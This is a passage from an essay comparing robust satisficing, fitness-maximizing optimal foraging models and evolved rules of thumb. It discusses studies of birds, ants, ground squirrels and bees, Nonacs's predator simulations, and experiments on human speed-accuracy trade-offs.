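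Rivals may matter even more. Ben-Haim describes survival in competition as being good enough, meeting the challenges of the environment, or beating the competition, but these are different things. What a bird needs to get through a cold night depends on its body and the weather, while what it needs to hold a territory or win a mate depends on how well its rivals are fed. If well-fed rivals raise the requirement from 0.9 to 1.05, the robust choice in Ben-Haim's model is to leave at once for the site with the higher estimate, as an intake maximizer would. A reader of the blog post similarly argued that competition forces firms to maximize profit. Ben-Haim replied that a firm only needs enough profit to keep going. That is fair, but competition can raise the amount a firm needs.

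Carmel and Ben-Haim also cite as support Darwin's observation that similar habitats in the Old and New Worlds contain very different living things. They argue that optimization would tend to produce similar organisms under similar constraints, whereas satisficing allows variety. But populations that start from different ancestors can improve steadily and still end up with different designs, so the variety is weak evidence for either view.

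If robust satisficers had dominated, one might expect people to use the strategy. Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes (2010), in *Robust versus optimal strategies for two-alternative forced choice tasks*, tested for it by studying how people trade speed against accuracy when they choose repeatedly between two alternatives. Only about 30% of the subjects achieved the best possible rate of reward. For the other 70%, robust satisficing explained the data less well than a maximin strategy, which guards against the worst case at a fixed level of uncertainty. This held when the uncertainty concerned the timing of the task, but neither strategy fitted well when it concerned the quality of the signal. The evidence is modest because the subjects had small rewards at stake rather than starvation, but it does not support the dominance claim.

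### Expected utility with a threshold

Nothing in the survival model counts against maximizing expected utility, the standard rule in decision theory, under which an agent gives each outcome a value, weights it by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose an animal gives a value of 1 to any intake at or above G_c and 0 to anything below. If a plan has a probability p of reaching G_c, its expected utility is

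1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

This animal maximizes its chance of survival. When a proxy theorem holds, the animal makes the same choice as the robust satisficer, apart from ties. Ben-Haim writes that robust satisficing is more likely than any other strategy to meet the requirement, but his theorem shows only that no strategy does better.

In the survival model, it doesn't matter that the animal lacks the probabilities expected utility requires, though this is the usual defense of robust satisficing. Whatever probabilities it uses, the animal with the step-shaped utility will never rank a less robust plan strictly above a more robust one. In the patch-leaving model it does have to compare the two patches, but if it treats their fractional errors as equally likely, it will again agree with the robust satisficer.

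In Ben-Haim's examples, the forager that does worse maximizes estimated intake, which treats a calorie beyond the threshold as worth as much as a calorie needed to reach it. He is objecting to that choice of what to maximize.

### A norm for people

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice for people. They argue that most decisions in life involve ambiguity as well as risk, and that trying to maximize utility under ambiguity may be self-deceptive. They recommend deciding what outcome would be good enough and then seeking the option that produces it "under the widest set of circumstances".

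*The Paradox of Choice* (Ben-Haim 2015), a set of lecture slides based on the article, illustrates this with a student choosing between universities. The student could score each one for reputation, location, housing and so on, weight the scores by importance and pick the highest total. But a famous professor may leave, the student's interests may change, and the list may omit something that matters. A robust satisficer instead decides what total would be satisfactory and picks the university whose scores and weights could be most wrong without its total falling below that level.

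A bird's survival threshold depends on its body and the weather, whereas a student chooses what score counts as satisfactory. In the survival model, raising the requirement from 0.9 to 1.05 reversed the choice, so a person who can set the requirement can often get whichever answer they like. Falling slightly short is also fatal for the bird, but an investor who wanted $1 million at retirement and ends up with $990,000 has lost very little.

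The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich (2010) attacked a preprint of the article partly on this ground in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. He objects that Schwartz and colleagues assume the person already knows what is good enough, when the hard part is deciding how much to ask for, since asking for more reduces robustness. His main complaint, in a mostly scornful review, is that info-gap robustness is local to one estimate and so doesn't identify the option that works in the widest set of circumstances.

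In his counterexample, the best estimate of an unknown number is 0. One option is satisfactory only if the number is between −1 and 1. The other is satisfactory unless the number is between 0.9 and 1 or between −1 and −0.9. Info-gap theory favors the first option because its robustness is 1 and the second's is 0.9, even though the second is satisfactory for almost every value.

This is a good objection to the article's wording, but it doesn't apply to the survival model. In that model, if a yield of 0.85 is enough to save the bird, so is every higher yield, so there can be no gaps. The argument is weaker for the student because each university has its own unknowns, as each patch does. The more robust university is therefore the safer choice only if the errors in the totals are similarly distributed once they are on a common scale.

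Schwartz and colleagues could drop the info-gap measure and count circumstances directly. Sniedovich points out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta published an operations research method for this in 1972. But Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a difficulty with counting in *Tough enough?*, a study of robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy. Rosenhead and his coauthors measured a decision's robustness by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it leaves open. They recognized that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with all outcomes equally likely and the step-shaped utility, which is 1 for acceptable outcomes and 0 for the rest.

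Mogensen and Thorstad worry that a norm meant for people without probabilities brings probabilities in "via the back door". They think one might avoid this by counting probability distributions instead of states of the world. Where the evidence doesn't single out one distribution as correct, the share of distributions under which an option does well is not the probability of anything. The objection is harder to avoid, they think, when one counts states of the world, since exactly one of those is real. Info-gap theory avoids counting by measuring distance from an estimate, but that leaves it open to Sniedovich's objection.

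They also ask why someone who wants robustness should satisfice instead of choosing the option that is best under the largest share of distributions. They answer with an analogy to voting. Suppose 40% of voters prefer a carbon tax and 60% prefer a tax combined with subsidies. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. If people can vote for every policy they find acceptable, the two versions no longer split the vote. Counting the distributions under which an option is satisfactory, rather than best, avoids the same kind of split.

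This defense allows people to care about gains above the threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisfactoriness as a necessary condition for a rational choice and using other grounds to decide between options that meet it equally well. For the bird that needs 0.9, staying all day and leaving for the last tenth are equally safe if yields can't be negative. The bird could then choose to leave because it expects to find more food that way.

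## The optimizers' reply: animals maximize survival or reproduction, not intake

Biologists in the optimizing tradition can accept almost everything in Ben-Haim's survival model, because a bird that maximized its chance of survival would make the same choices as the robust satisficer. On their view, the intake maximizer does badly because it maximizes the wrong thing. They would instead work out what food is worth to the animal, given its reserves, its predators and its chances of breeding, and then find the behavior that maximizes that value, without appealing to satisficing.

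### When more food doesn't mean more fitness

Intake is a good currency only if the strategy that brings in the most food also produces the most fitness. Suppose a predator's fitness is the square root of the energy it gains, so each extra joule adds less fitness than the last. One way of hunting always brings it 100 joules, for a fitness of 10. Another brings 16 joules half the time and 196 the other half. This averages 106 joules, but fitness is either 4 or 14, which averages only 9. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which implies that variation in intake lowers average fitness when returns diminish.

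In *Uncertainty in foraging success and its consequences on fitness*, Okuyama (2022) applied the inequality to a standard model of a predator that meets a good kind of prey and a poorer kind. A predator maximizing its rate of intake always attacks the good prey. It attacks the poorer prey either every time or never, depending only on how common the good prey are. In Okuyama's simulations, the predator's policy affected both the average and the variability of its intake over a limited period. If fitness doesn't rise in proportion to intake, the all-or-nothing rule can fail, and the best policy can also depend on how common the poorer prey are. Assuming that predators maximize fitness rather than intake therefore produces new predictions that experiments could prove wrong.

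### The dispute over ants and ground squirrels

In 1992 David Ward argued in the journal *Oikos* that optimal foraging theory lacked rivals and that satisficing could be one. Part of his evidence came from experiments that Nonacs and Dill had run on the ant *Lasius pallitarsis*. They replied in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* (1993) that the ants had behaved as optimizers and that satisficing was not a coherent alternative.

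Nonacs and Dill gave each ant colony an unlimited supply of one of five liquid diets, the weakest of them a sixteenth of full strength. Colonies on the full-strength diet did not grow significantly more than colonies on the half-strength one. Ward inferred that the ants could satisfice by showing no preference between these two diets. But when Nonacs and Dill offered colonies two patches that differed only in food concentration, the ants consistently preferred the richer food. When the patches differed only in danger, they preferred the safer one.

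The most informative experiment put the richer food in the more dangerous patch. An ant colony that maximized its energy intake would always favor the richer food, and one that minimized deaths would always favor the safer patch. A colony that maximized its growth would weigh the extra brood it could raise on better food against the workers it would lose. The difference in calories did not significantly predict how much the ants used the dangerous patch, but the difference in expected growth explained 82% of the variation. Colonies used the two patches equally when the extra growth roughly made up for the deaths.

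This is good evidence that growth is a better currency than calories for these ants. It is weaker evidence against satisficing, because Nonacs and Dill compared three things that a colony might maximize and did not test a satisficing model with a definite requirement. To answer Ward's claim that satisficing is the simpler explanation, they did sketch a satisficing model in which colonies forage enough to keep growing and avoid predators enough to keep up their numbers. Ants in that model still have to respond to both food and danger, so it is no simpler than the optimizing model.

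Ward's other example was M. E. Ritchie's 1988 study of Columbian ground squirrels, in which 63% of the squirrels foraged optimally and the rest had lower reproductive success. Ward thought that if the optimizing view were right, the genes for optimal foraging should have spread to the whole population. Nonacs and Dill answered that variation can persist, especially where the environment keeps changing, and that the share of optimal foragers should rise if the habitat stays the same. The other squirrels' lower success also seems to weaken Ward's case more than his critics', since it means their foraging was not good enough to match the optimal foragers' reproductive success.

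### Whether anyone can test satisficing

Nonacs and Dill asked whether Ward would still see satisficing if 99% of the squirrels foraged optimally. Stephens and Krebs had objected in 1986 that satisficing makes no testable predictions, and Nonacs and Dill developed the objection by considering what the word might mean. If it means doing enough to survive and reproduce, every living animal satisfices. If it means feeding until some minimum is met, an observer can say that any animal that refuses food must have had enough.

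Ward also applied the term "satisficing" to animals that lack the time or information to find the best option and so use a rule of thumb. Nonacs and Dill replied that a population using a poor rule would lose out to animals with a better one, while a good rule might well be optimal under the constraint. If an animal has less than a second to decide, for example, the best it can do is use a quick rule that usually works. They concluded that satisficing is "just another name for the null hypothesis".

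The objection applies to optimizing too. Nonacs and Dill accept that a perfectly adapted organism leaves the most offspring by definition, and they advise ecologists not to test whether animals are optimal overall. Experiments can only refute particular claims about currencies and constraints. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in a general attack on optimal foraging theory, note that such tests assume biologists can judge a strategy by some criterion without already knowing the animal's fitness. The ant experiments met that condition because Nonacs and Dill measured how much brood a load of each food produced separately from the ants' choices. But a satisficing model with a stated requirement could also meet it.

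Ward replied in the same issue of *Oikos*, calling in the title for "multiple working hypotheses". The request was reasonable, but according to Carmel and Ben-Haim, nobody built a mathematical model of satisficing with testable predictions for more than a decade. They agree with Stephens and Krebs that this was a serious deficiency, and their patch-leaving model corrects it by making predictions that could prove false. Nonacs and Dill were therefore wrong to say that satisficing can be defined only by what it is not.

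Carmel and Ben-Haim also anticipate the reply that their animal is just an optimizer with limited information. They argue that robustness is "epistemic", a property of the animal's knowledge, whereas the animal's energy reserves and the danger from predators are facts about its body and surroundings. But an estimated probability is a property of knowledge as well, so a forager that maximized its estimated chance of survival would also rely on something epistemic. The difference is that the animal can work out robustness without probabilities.

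They add that the animal does optimize in one sense, because it faces a Pareto trade-off between robustness and energy, in which it can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. But an animal that needs 300 joules to survive can't accept less in return for more robustness. It could aim higher, but then something has to determine how much higher. The obvious candidate is how much the extra energy would add to its fitness, which is what the optimizers say animals maximize.

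### A simulation with predators

In *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, Nonacs (2001) estimated how much an animal loses by maximizing intake when survival or reproduction is what counts. The estimate came from simulations of foragers that could starve or be killed by predators.

Each patch in the simulation has 20 hiding places, with 12 prey in a rich patch, 8 in a medium one and 4 in a poor one. In each time step, the forager searches one hiding place at random, and it may return to one it has already emptied. A prey item provides 5 units of energy, and staying alive uses 1 unit per step. The forager starves if its reserves fall to 0, and it can hold at most 50 units. Moving to another patch takes no time, but it uses an extra unit of energy and carries a 5% risk of death.

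Predators lie in wait in some of the patches. A forager that has spent a while in a patch unharmed is probably in a safe one, so Nonacs made the risk fall with time:

risk of death in step t = 0.1 × e^(−0.2(t − 1))

This gives 10% in the first step, 4.5% in the fifth and 1.7% in the tenth. After the thirtieth step, the risk stays constant at about 0.03%.

Nonacs ran the model with three definitions of fitness:

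- **Survival:** the forager only has to stay alive, like a small bird in winter. Being alive with large reserves is worth no more at the end than being alive with small ones, which is the step-shaped utility again.
- **Reproduction:** a parent either eats each prey item or gives it to its young, and its fitness depends on how much food it provides for them over its lifetime.
- **Mating:** each patch also hides four potential mates, and a forager with larger reserves is more likely to mate with one it meets.

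He found the best policy for each by stochastic dynamic programming, a method that starts at the end of the animal's time and works backward. For step 250, the last, the computer compares staying with moving for every combination of reserves, prey left and time already spent in the patch, which makes 50 × 13 × 30, or 19,500 combinations. It records the better choice in each and the fitness the animal can expect from it. It then does the same for step 249, using the values for step 250 to judge where each choice leads, and continues back to step 1. In the survival version, the value of staying with reserves S and n prey left is, in outline,

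(1 − risk) × [(n/20) × V(S + 4, n − 1) + (1 − n/20) × V(S − 1, n)],

where V is the value of the forager's situation in the next step if it chooses well from then on. Its reserves rise by 4 after a catch because it gains 5 and uses 1. By step 1, the end is so far away that it no longer affects the decisions, and the result is a policy that depends on the forager's state.

Nonacs then simulated 20,000 foragers that followed this policy until they died, and repeated the simulation with foragers that followed the MVT. The table gives the MVT foragers' fitness as a percentage of the state-dependent foragers' fitness.

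| Conditions | Survival | Reproduction | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21 | 78 | 45 |
| No risk while moving | 24 | 82 | 51 |
| Constant risk within patches | 78 | 96 | 84 |
| All risks a tenth of baseline | 75 | 79 | 97 |
| Richer patches more dangerous | 19 | 69 | 35 |
| Conditions matching the MVT's assumptions | 98 | 99 | 91 |

Removing the danger of travel hardly helped the MVT foragers, but making the risk within patches constant helped them a lot, because their main mistake was leaving patches that had become safe. At baseline, a forager that moved had about a 14.5% chance of dying on the way or in its first step in the new patch, compared with 1.7% if it stayed for a tenth step in the old one. Maximizing intake harmed parents less because their fitness came directly from the food they collected.

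The 98% for survival is less impressive than it looks. Under those conditions, predators kill 5% of the foragers in every step wherever they are, so the average forager can't live much longer than 20 steps. Foragers start with enough energy to go 10 to 40 steps without eating, so many die before they are in danger of starving, whatever their strategy. The result shows that an intake maximizer does well when its behavior can't affect the main cause of death, but it is weak evidence about animals with few predators and little food.

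Nonacs also tested a rule under which the animal minimizes the ratio of predation risk to growth. This rule had accurately predicted where the young of several fish species feed. In the baseline simulation it reached 32% of the best fitness for survival, 87% for reproduction and 60% for mating. Over all the conditions it did only slightly better than the MVT. Including predation risk in the rule was not enough to match the best foragers, which also responded to their own reserves and to how the danger changed during a visit.

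### Why the best forager stays longer and carries less fat

An animal has to forage to avoid starving, but foraging exposes it to predators. The best balance depends on its reserves, because another meal may save an animal with 3 units left but is worth little to one with 45.

In Nonacs's model, a forager in a patch with n prey gains an average of 5n/20 − 1 units of energy per step, so it breaks even with four prey left and loses energy with fewer. A forager with 5 units can't stay long in a patch with fewer than four prey. One with 40 can stay for many steps, slowly using up its reserves in a patch that has become safe. The MVT forager leaves at the same point whatever its reserves. Under the best policy, foragers therefore stay longer than the MVT forager, and well-fed ones generally leave less food behind. Most of the real animals in Nonacs's survey of earlier studies also overstayed,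 though this alone isn't enough to choose between his explanation and Carmel and Ben-Haim's.

The same behavior limits the forager's reserves. As reserves grow, a dangerous move to a fuller patch becomes less worthwhile, so the forager stays where it is and its reserves fall again. In the baseline simulation, reserves settled at 38.2 units out of 50 when only survival counted. Parents averaged 8.3 because they gave so much food to their young, and foragers looking for mates averaged 41.5. All three averages were 15–25% lower than for MVT foragers.

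A common explanation for why birds carry less fat than they could is that extra weight makes it harder to escape predators. Nonacs's foragers stay lean without any such penalty, which is controversial. Houston, Welton and McNamara had argued in 1997 that similar results came from errors in building the models. In one earlier model that ran for 80 days, a bird with full reserves could live for 267 days without eating, so it never needed to forage. They also objected that the predicted reserves depend on the maximum the modeler chooses. Nonacs found that raising the maximum from 50 to 60 did raise the average from 38 to 46, but he replied that the average remained at about three-quarters of the maximum. That is a fair defense of the general result, but a biologist would have to measure a real bird's maximum to predict its reserves.

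The model's more distinctive prediction is that animals should respond differently to different kinds of predators. When Nonacs added a refuge with no food and no danger, survival maximizers spent only 0.5% of their time there at baseline, because they could make a feeding patch safer by staying in it. When the risk stayed constant, as it might with predators that move around, they spent 48% of their time in the refuge. Nonacs suggests that desert rodents might stay longer in each patch to avoid rattlesnakes, but hide to avoid owls. Carmel and Ben-Haim's model has no predators, so it makes no prediction about this.

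### What remains in dispute

Even if both sides agree that survival is the goal, they can disagree about whether the animal has probabilities it can use. Real animals may know much less than Nonacs's best foragers, which follow a policy based on the exact odds of finding prey and meeting predators. These foragers also recognize how rich a patch is and keep track of how much food is left.

*Irrational choice and the value of information* defends optimality models against the complaint that animals can't do the calculations. It argues that the complaint applies to how an animal decides, not to models of the behavior that selection has produced. This is a good answer to Simon's point about limited abilities, but a weaker one to Knight's point about missing information, because selection can't supply that information in surroundings new to the species.

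But being wrong about the odds or the limits may not matter much. Nonacs's foragers lived 97.2% as long as the best ones when they followed a policy designed for a maximum of 60 units but could store only 50. He also describes Bernard Roitberg's model of fruit flies looking for fruit in which to lay eggs. Flies that overestimated or underestimated how quickly they would find new patches did nearly as well as the optimum unless their errors were large. When they were, the pessimists did worse than the optimists, and Roitberg found that optimistic behavior was more common among wild flies. This challenges the idea that caution is the best response to bad estimates, though a fly with eggs to lay may lose more from missed opportunities than a bird that only has to survive the night.

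In *Suboptimal foraging theory*, Railsback (2022) takes a middle position. He considers state-based optimization powerful for modeling trade-offs such as growth against risk, but argues that using approximations and inaccurate predictions can produce better models of behavior. An animal in such a model pursues future fitness without knowing the exact odds, but it is not a robust satisficer.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "satisficing". Davidson and El Hady use it for a forager that values extra food less as its intake rises, which is a change of currency. In *Optimal Use of Resources*, Weclaw (2010) simulated elk and proposed rules that combine satisficing with the MVT and time limits, and concluded that following them should maximize fitness. In both cases, satisficing is part of an optimizing model, as Nonacs and Dill said it would be.

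Robust satisficing is a separate theory only where it leads to different choices than maximizing the chance of survival would. In the earlier example with competitors, staying in the current patch was more robust but less likely to succeed, so a survival maximizer that knew the odds would move. The theories also differ when an animal expects to fall short of its survival threshold whatever it does, because a survival maximizer can still choose the more variable food if that gives it a better chance of surviving.

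An experimenter could let animals learn the odds in the competitor example and see whether they move. But if they moved, Carmel and Ben-Haim could object that the animals no longer faced Knightian uncertainty. Testing animals in unfamiliar surroundings would answer that objection, but the optimizers would then have to say in advance what odds the animals were using. If they chose the odds afterward, they could explain almost any behavior, the same complaint Nonacs and Dill had made about satisficing.

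## The third view: selection builds rules of thumb

Biologists who use optimality models usually don't study the rules that animals follow, because they assume selection has tuned those rules to produce nearly optimal behavior. Other biologists, and some psychologists, study the rules themselves. They think a decision rule persists in a lineage because it has worked well across all the conditions the lineage has met. In any single choice, the rule may neither maximize anything nor secure a set amount of food.

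### Selection acts on the whole rule

Whether finding a prey item should make a forager more or less inclined to stay in a patch depends on the habitat, as Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) explain in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*. Suppose patches hold an average of five items. If every patch holds exactly five, the first find leaves only four, so the forager should become more inclined to leave. If half the patches hold ten and half hold none, the first find shows that nine are left, so the forager should stay. If items are distributed at random, the number found doesn't indicate how many remain, and the best rule is to spend the same time in every patch. A forager that used the rule for uneven patches in a habitat of even ones would become more inclined to stay in each patch as the patch emptied.

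In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues call a rule ecologically rational if it fits the statistical structure of the environment in which it evolved. They think many apparent errors in laboratory animals come from such rules. In nature, conditions vary but also tend to persist, so today's food supply resembles yesterday's. Many experiments remove this persistence, and the animals may go on responding as if it were there.

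For example, birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they learned about when hungry to one they learned about when well fed, even when the two are equally good and, in some experiments, when the other is better. Fawcett and colleagues describe simulations in which this bias evolves because conditions alternate slowly between rich and poor, the best food differs between the two, and the animals can't perceive the conditions directly. Hunger is then a sign of hard times, when choosing correctly matters most. Animals with this bias tend to pick the food that gets them through a shortage, as a careful satisficer would, using only a learning rule that gives extra weight to food eaten when hungry.

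But selection doesn't always favor caution. Suppose predators are equally likely to be numerous or scarce, and an animal must survive ten days to breed. A cautious animal has a 60% chance of surviving each day when predators are numerous and 95% when they are scarce, because hiding leaves it less time to feed. A bold animal's chances are 50% and 98%.

| Period | Cautious animal survives | Bold animal survives |
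|---|---|---|
| One day | 77.5% | 74.0% |
| Ten days, with predator numbers varying independently each day | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Ten days, with predator numbers constant throughout | 30.2% | 40.9% |

If predators stay numerous for all ten days, both animals almost certainly die, so the difference between them matters mainly when predators are scarce, and boldness is better then. Fawcett and colleagues conclude that persistent danger can favor animals that behave as if the world were safer than it is. A planner who guarded against the worst case would choose caution in every row of the table.

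According to a standard principle of rational choice, adding an option to a menu should never make an agent choose one of the old options more often. Fawcett and colleagues describe a forager that violates this principle while maximizing its survival. It can feed at a safe site with little food or a riskier site with more. If a third site, very rich and very dangerous, is likely to stay available, the forager can feed at the safe site and let its reserves run down, because it can use the third site in an emergency. Without the third site, it has to feed at the riskier of the first two. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, also argue that an individual that maximizes can violate the principles of rational choice. An experimenter therefore can't conclude from such violations that an animal isn't maximizing.

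Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may perform well where they evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new environment such as a laboratory. They illustrate this with the debate over whether animals maximize their gains or follow the matching law, under which an animal divides its choices among food sources in proportion to what it gets from each. They also allow that biologists may instead have been wrong about what is optimal because they studied it in too simple a setting.

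In a reply to commentators on their article, Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) describe a rule that can produce matching. A bee switches to another species of flower after finding a certain number of empty flowers in a row. Suppose the number is one, and two-thirds of one species' flowers hold nectar but only one-third of the other's. The bee then averages 3 visits in a row to the richer species and 1.5 to the poorer, matching the two-to-one ratio of full flowers. It finds nectar on 56% of its visits, when it could have had 67% by staying with the richer species. In the wild, though, many bees compete for the same flowers, and the rule spreads them out so that no bee could do better by going elsewhere.

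### Why a simple rule can beat a complicated one

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer are more interested in how accurate simple rules can be than in how easy they are to follow. Their main example is Take The Best, a rule for deciding which of two things ranks higher. It checks one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first cue that distinguishes the two. To guess which of two German cities is larger, it might first check whether each has a team in the top football league. It predicted about as well as multiple regression, or better, in this task and in 19 other comparisons using real data.

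Regression estimates a weight for every cue, and in a small sample those weights partly reflect chance patterns that won't recur. A lineage that finely adjusted its foraging to a few unusual years would have the same problem. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer don't claim that simple rules are always better. They admit that they tested mostly simple rules, so they may have missed a complicated rule that did just as well. They also admit that some statistical methods guard against fitting chance patterns.

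In *On the optimality of coarse behavior rules*, Bookstaber and Langsam (1985) compare rules that adjust carefully to cues in the environment with coarse rules that respond less flexibly. They argue that coarse rules suit conditions nobody foresaw. In Hutchinson and Gigerenzer's summary, modelers who leave out many uncertainties bias their predictions toward complex rules.

For example, suppose a bird can use the morning temperature to choose where to feed. A careful rule that uses temperature brings in 110 joules when temperature predicts the food supply and 60 when it doesn't, while a coarse rule that ignores temperature always brings in 100. A modeler who assumes that temperature always predicts the food supply will recommend the careful rule, but the coarse rule brings in more on average if the prediction fails on more than one day in five.

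The coarse rule gives the bird some of the protection that Carmel and Ben-Haim want from robust satisficing, though the bird doesn't estimate anything, set a requirement or measure robustness. But if temperature had always predicted food in the lineage's past, selection would have favored the careful rule, and the birds would be unprepared the first time temperature failed to predict food.

### Reliable food without a threshold

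Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, simulated two foragers with no survival threshold. In each round, one of two patches is better, but the forager doesn't know which. It can spend a time step on a clue, which in their main simulations points to the better patch three times in four, or commit to a patch and gain or lose 100 points. The better patch brings the gain with probability q, and the worse patch brings the loss with the same probability. After each commitment, the better patch changes with probability ε. The forager has ten time steps in all.

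Both foragers update their beliefs by Bayes's theorem and plan over all their remaining steps. One maximizes reward, while the other maximizes information, choosing whatever it expects to reduce its uncertainty most and giving no weight to the reward itself.

The reward maximizer tended to earn more on average, by about 25–33% of the reward for one correct choice, but the information maximizer's earnings were more consistent. Barendregt and colleagues measured reliability as the mean reward rate divided by its standard deviation, and the information maximizer scored higher across a broad range of conditions.

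They tested this by varying q, ε and how much weight the foragers gave to the future. When feedback was unreliable, or when both foragers committed at every step, their average rewards were nearly the same. As the foragers gave less weight to the future, the information maximizer's advantage in reliability grew. A reward maximizer that ignored the future entirely stopped looking for clues and only committed. In highly changeable or unreliable environments, it then earned less than the information maximizer even on average. Both foragers always knew q, ε and the quality of the clues, so they faced risk rather than Knightian uncertainty, and these tests don't show what happens when a forager is wrong about its environment.

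The reliability measure is also an imperfect guide to survival. It has the same form as Ben-Haim's robustness formula, (estimate − requirement) / likely error, but with a requirement of zero. Suppose the information maximizer averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 20, the reward maximizer averages 80 with a standard deviation of 40, and both scores are normally distributed. The information maximizer has the higher ratio, 2.5 against 2. If a forager needs 10 points to survive, the information maximizer reaches that total 97.7% of the time and the reward maximizer 96.0%. If it needs 30, the figures are 84% and 89%, so the reward maximizer is safer.

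Neither forager follows a rule of thumb, since both plan ahead in a way few animals could. But the comparison shows that a forager can have steady earnings without trying to secure enough of anything.

### A direct test in people

The test of human choices that counted against Ben-Haim's dominance claim compared robust satisficing directly with its rivals. Zacksenhouse and colleagues analyzed quick decisions by 80 people. Twenty judged moving patterns, and sixty judged whether most of 100 positions on a screen held stars or were empty. They earned money for correct answers, a cent each in the first experiment. Each block of trials lasted a fixed time, so people who answered slowly completed fewer trials, but people who rushed made more mistakes.

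The theory assumes that evidence builds up noisily in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold that the person has set. For any error rate p, there is then one decision time that maximizes the rate of reward. As a fraction of the delay between decisions, it is

1 / [1/(p·ln((1 − p)/p)) + 1/(1 − 2p)].

A person can answer correctly at once if the stimulus is obvious, and should guess at once if it is impossible to identify. Decisions should take longest when the error rate is about 17%, at 19% of the delay, or 0.38 seconds for a two-second delay. The subjects who earned less than the best rate of reward generally took longer than this.

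Zacksenhouse and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the length of the delays could explain the slowness. People misjudge time intervals, and someone who thinks the delays may be longer than they seem should deliberate for longer, because a little extra thought adds proportionally less to a long trial. A worst-case planner sets a limit on how far off their estimate of the delay could be and prepares for the longest delay within that limit. Robust satisficing predicts a slightly different curve of decision time against error rate, with the longest decisions at an error rate of 13.5%.

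| Account of the subjects' behavior | How many times less probable it makes the data than the best account does |
|---|---|
| Worst-case planning, uncertain delays | 1 (best) |
| Robust satisficing, uncertain delays | 14 |
| Maximizing reward rate, with an added weight on accuracy | 43 |
| Worst-case planning, uncertain signal quality | More than 10 billion |
| Maximizing reward rate alone | More than 10²⁸ |

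The subjects don't seem to have been maximizers who misjudged the delays at random, because random errors should make people too fast about as often as too slow. In the middle 60% of earners, only 26% of performances were faster than the optimal curve, and in the bottom 10% none were.

The evidence against robust satisficing is weaker than this ranking suggests. A factor of 14 is modest next to the others in the table, and the best account fits the bottom 10% of earners only if they prepared for delays nearly seven times as long as they estimated, or almost 14 seconds when the estimate was two. It seems more likely that some of them disliked being wrong or weren't concentrating. But the data are only about three times as probable under robust satisficing as under the account in which people maximize reward but also care about accuracy.

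The payments also matched the theory poorly. Every correct answer earned the same amount, so the task had no threshold and people had no particular reason to satisfice. Zacksenhouse and colleagues suggest instead paying a fixed reward for reaching a set level of performance. If people are robust satisficers when they have a requirement to meet, their behavior under this scheme should move toward the robust-satisficing curve.

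### Inferring a procedure from behavior

Even a perfect fit would leave the procedure uncertain. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyze a satisficing rule that is precise enough to show why. The agent always picks the option with the highest value, where an option's value is

(its share of past trials) × (its average reward − the aspiration level).

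A bee could apply this to the two species of flower, counting a full flower as 1 and an empty one as 0, and aspiring to an average of 1, which means nectar in every flower. The value of each species is then minus the number of empty flowers the bee has found there, divided by its total number of visits, so the bee goes to the species where it has found fewer empty flowers. If it breaks ties by switching after an empty flower and staying after a full one, it changes species after every empty flower and at no other time, like the bee that follows the one-empty-flower rule. A biologist who recorded every visit could not tell which bee was pursuing an unreachable goal and which had no goal.

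The two bees would behave differently if the requirement changed. With an aspiration level of 0.5, the satisficing bee would soon settle on the richer species, where it finds nectar two-thirds of the time, while the other bee would keep switching. A bee that maximized its intake would settle on the richer species under either requirement, once it had learned which species was richer. An experimenter might lower a real bee's aspiration level by feeding it beforehand, but only if that level depends on how much the bee needs.

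Shinriki and colleagues also predict that an animal's estimate of an option it has given up will move toward its current aspiration level. Suppose a forager with an aspiration level of 0.6 has made half of its first 100 visits to a site that gave an average reward of 0.3. Their rule can also be written as an estimate, which for this site is 0.45, midway between the average reward and the aspiration level. If the forager spends its next 100 visits elsewhere, the estimate rises to 0.525, although the forager has learned nothing new about the site. An animal that forgot might also change its estimate of an abandoned site, but the estimate would have no reason to move toward the animal's current aspiration level.

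Another approach is to watch how an animal or person gathers information. Suppose three yes-or-no cues have weights of 1, ½ and ¼. The first outweighs the other two together, and the second outweighs the third, so Take The Best always gives the same answer as adding up all the weights. But only a person who adds them up needs to look at every cue. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer mention a similar question that was settled by timing. People could compare 72 with 58 by looking only at the first digits, but the time they take also depends on the second digits, so they can't be using the first digits alone.

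Evidence that animals reliably get enough food therefore does not by itself show that they satisfice. They may be maximizing survival or information, or following a rule that happens to give steady results. Even a dislike of variable food could come from how animals perceive amounts.

Testing animals in unfamiliar environments could help separate these explanations. If an animal matches because its ancestors competed for food, it should keep matching when it forages alone, even if matching gets it less food, whereas an animal that maximizes its intake should stop once it has had time to learn. But a defender of evolved rules can explain almost any mistake by imagining an ancestral environment where it would have made sense, so this view can be as hard to refute as satisficing once was.

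Fawcett and colleagues recognize the danger and want models that predict where a bias should be strongest. They expect some biases to be stronger in animals that rely on short-lived, clumped food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers. They also suggest exposing groups of animals to conditions that change at different rates, or letting fruit flies or nematodes evolve under such conditions for many generations, so that the experimenter would know which environment had shaped the rule.

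## Why animals stay too long in food patches

Carmel and Ben-Haim's main evidence for robust satisficing is that animals usually stay in food patches longer than the marginal value theorem (MVT) predicts. This overstaying is well documented in birds, fish, mammals and insects. But Carmel and Ben-Haim could not measure how much energy the animals needed, and several other theories also predict overstaying.

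### Two surveys with the same totals

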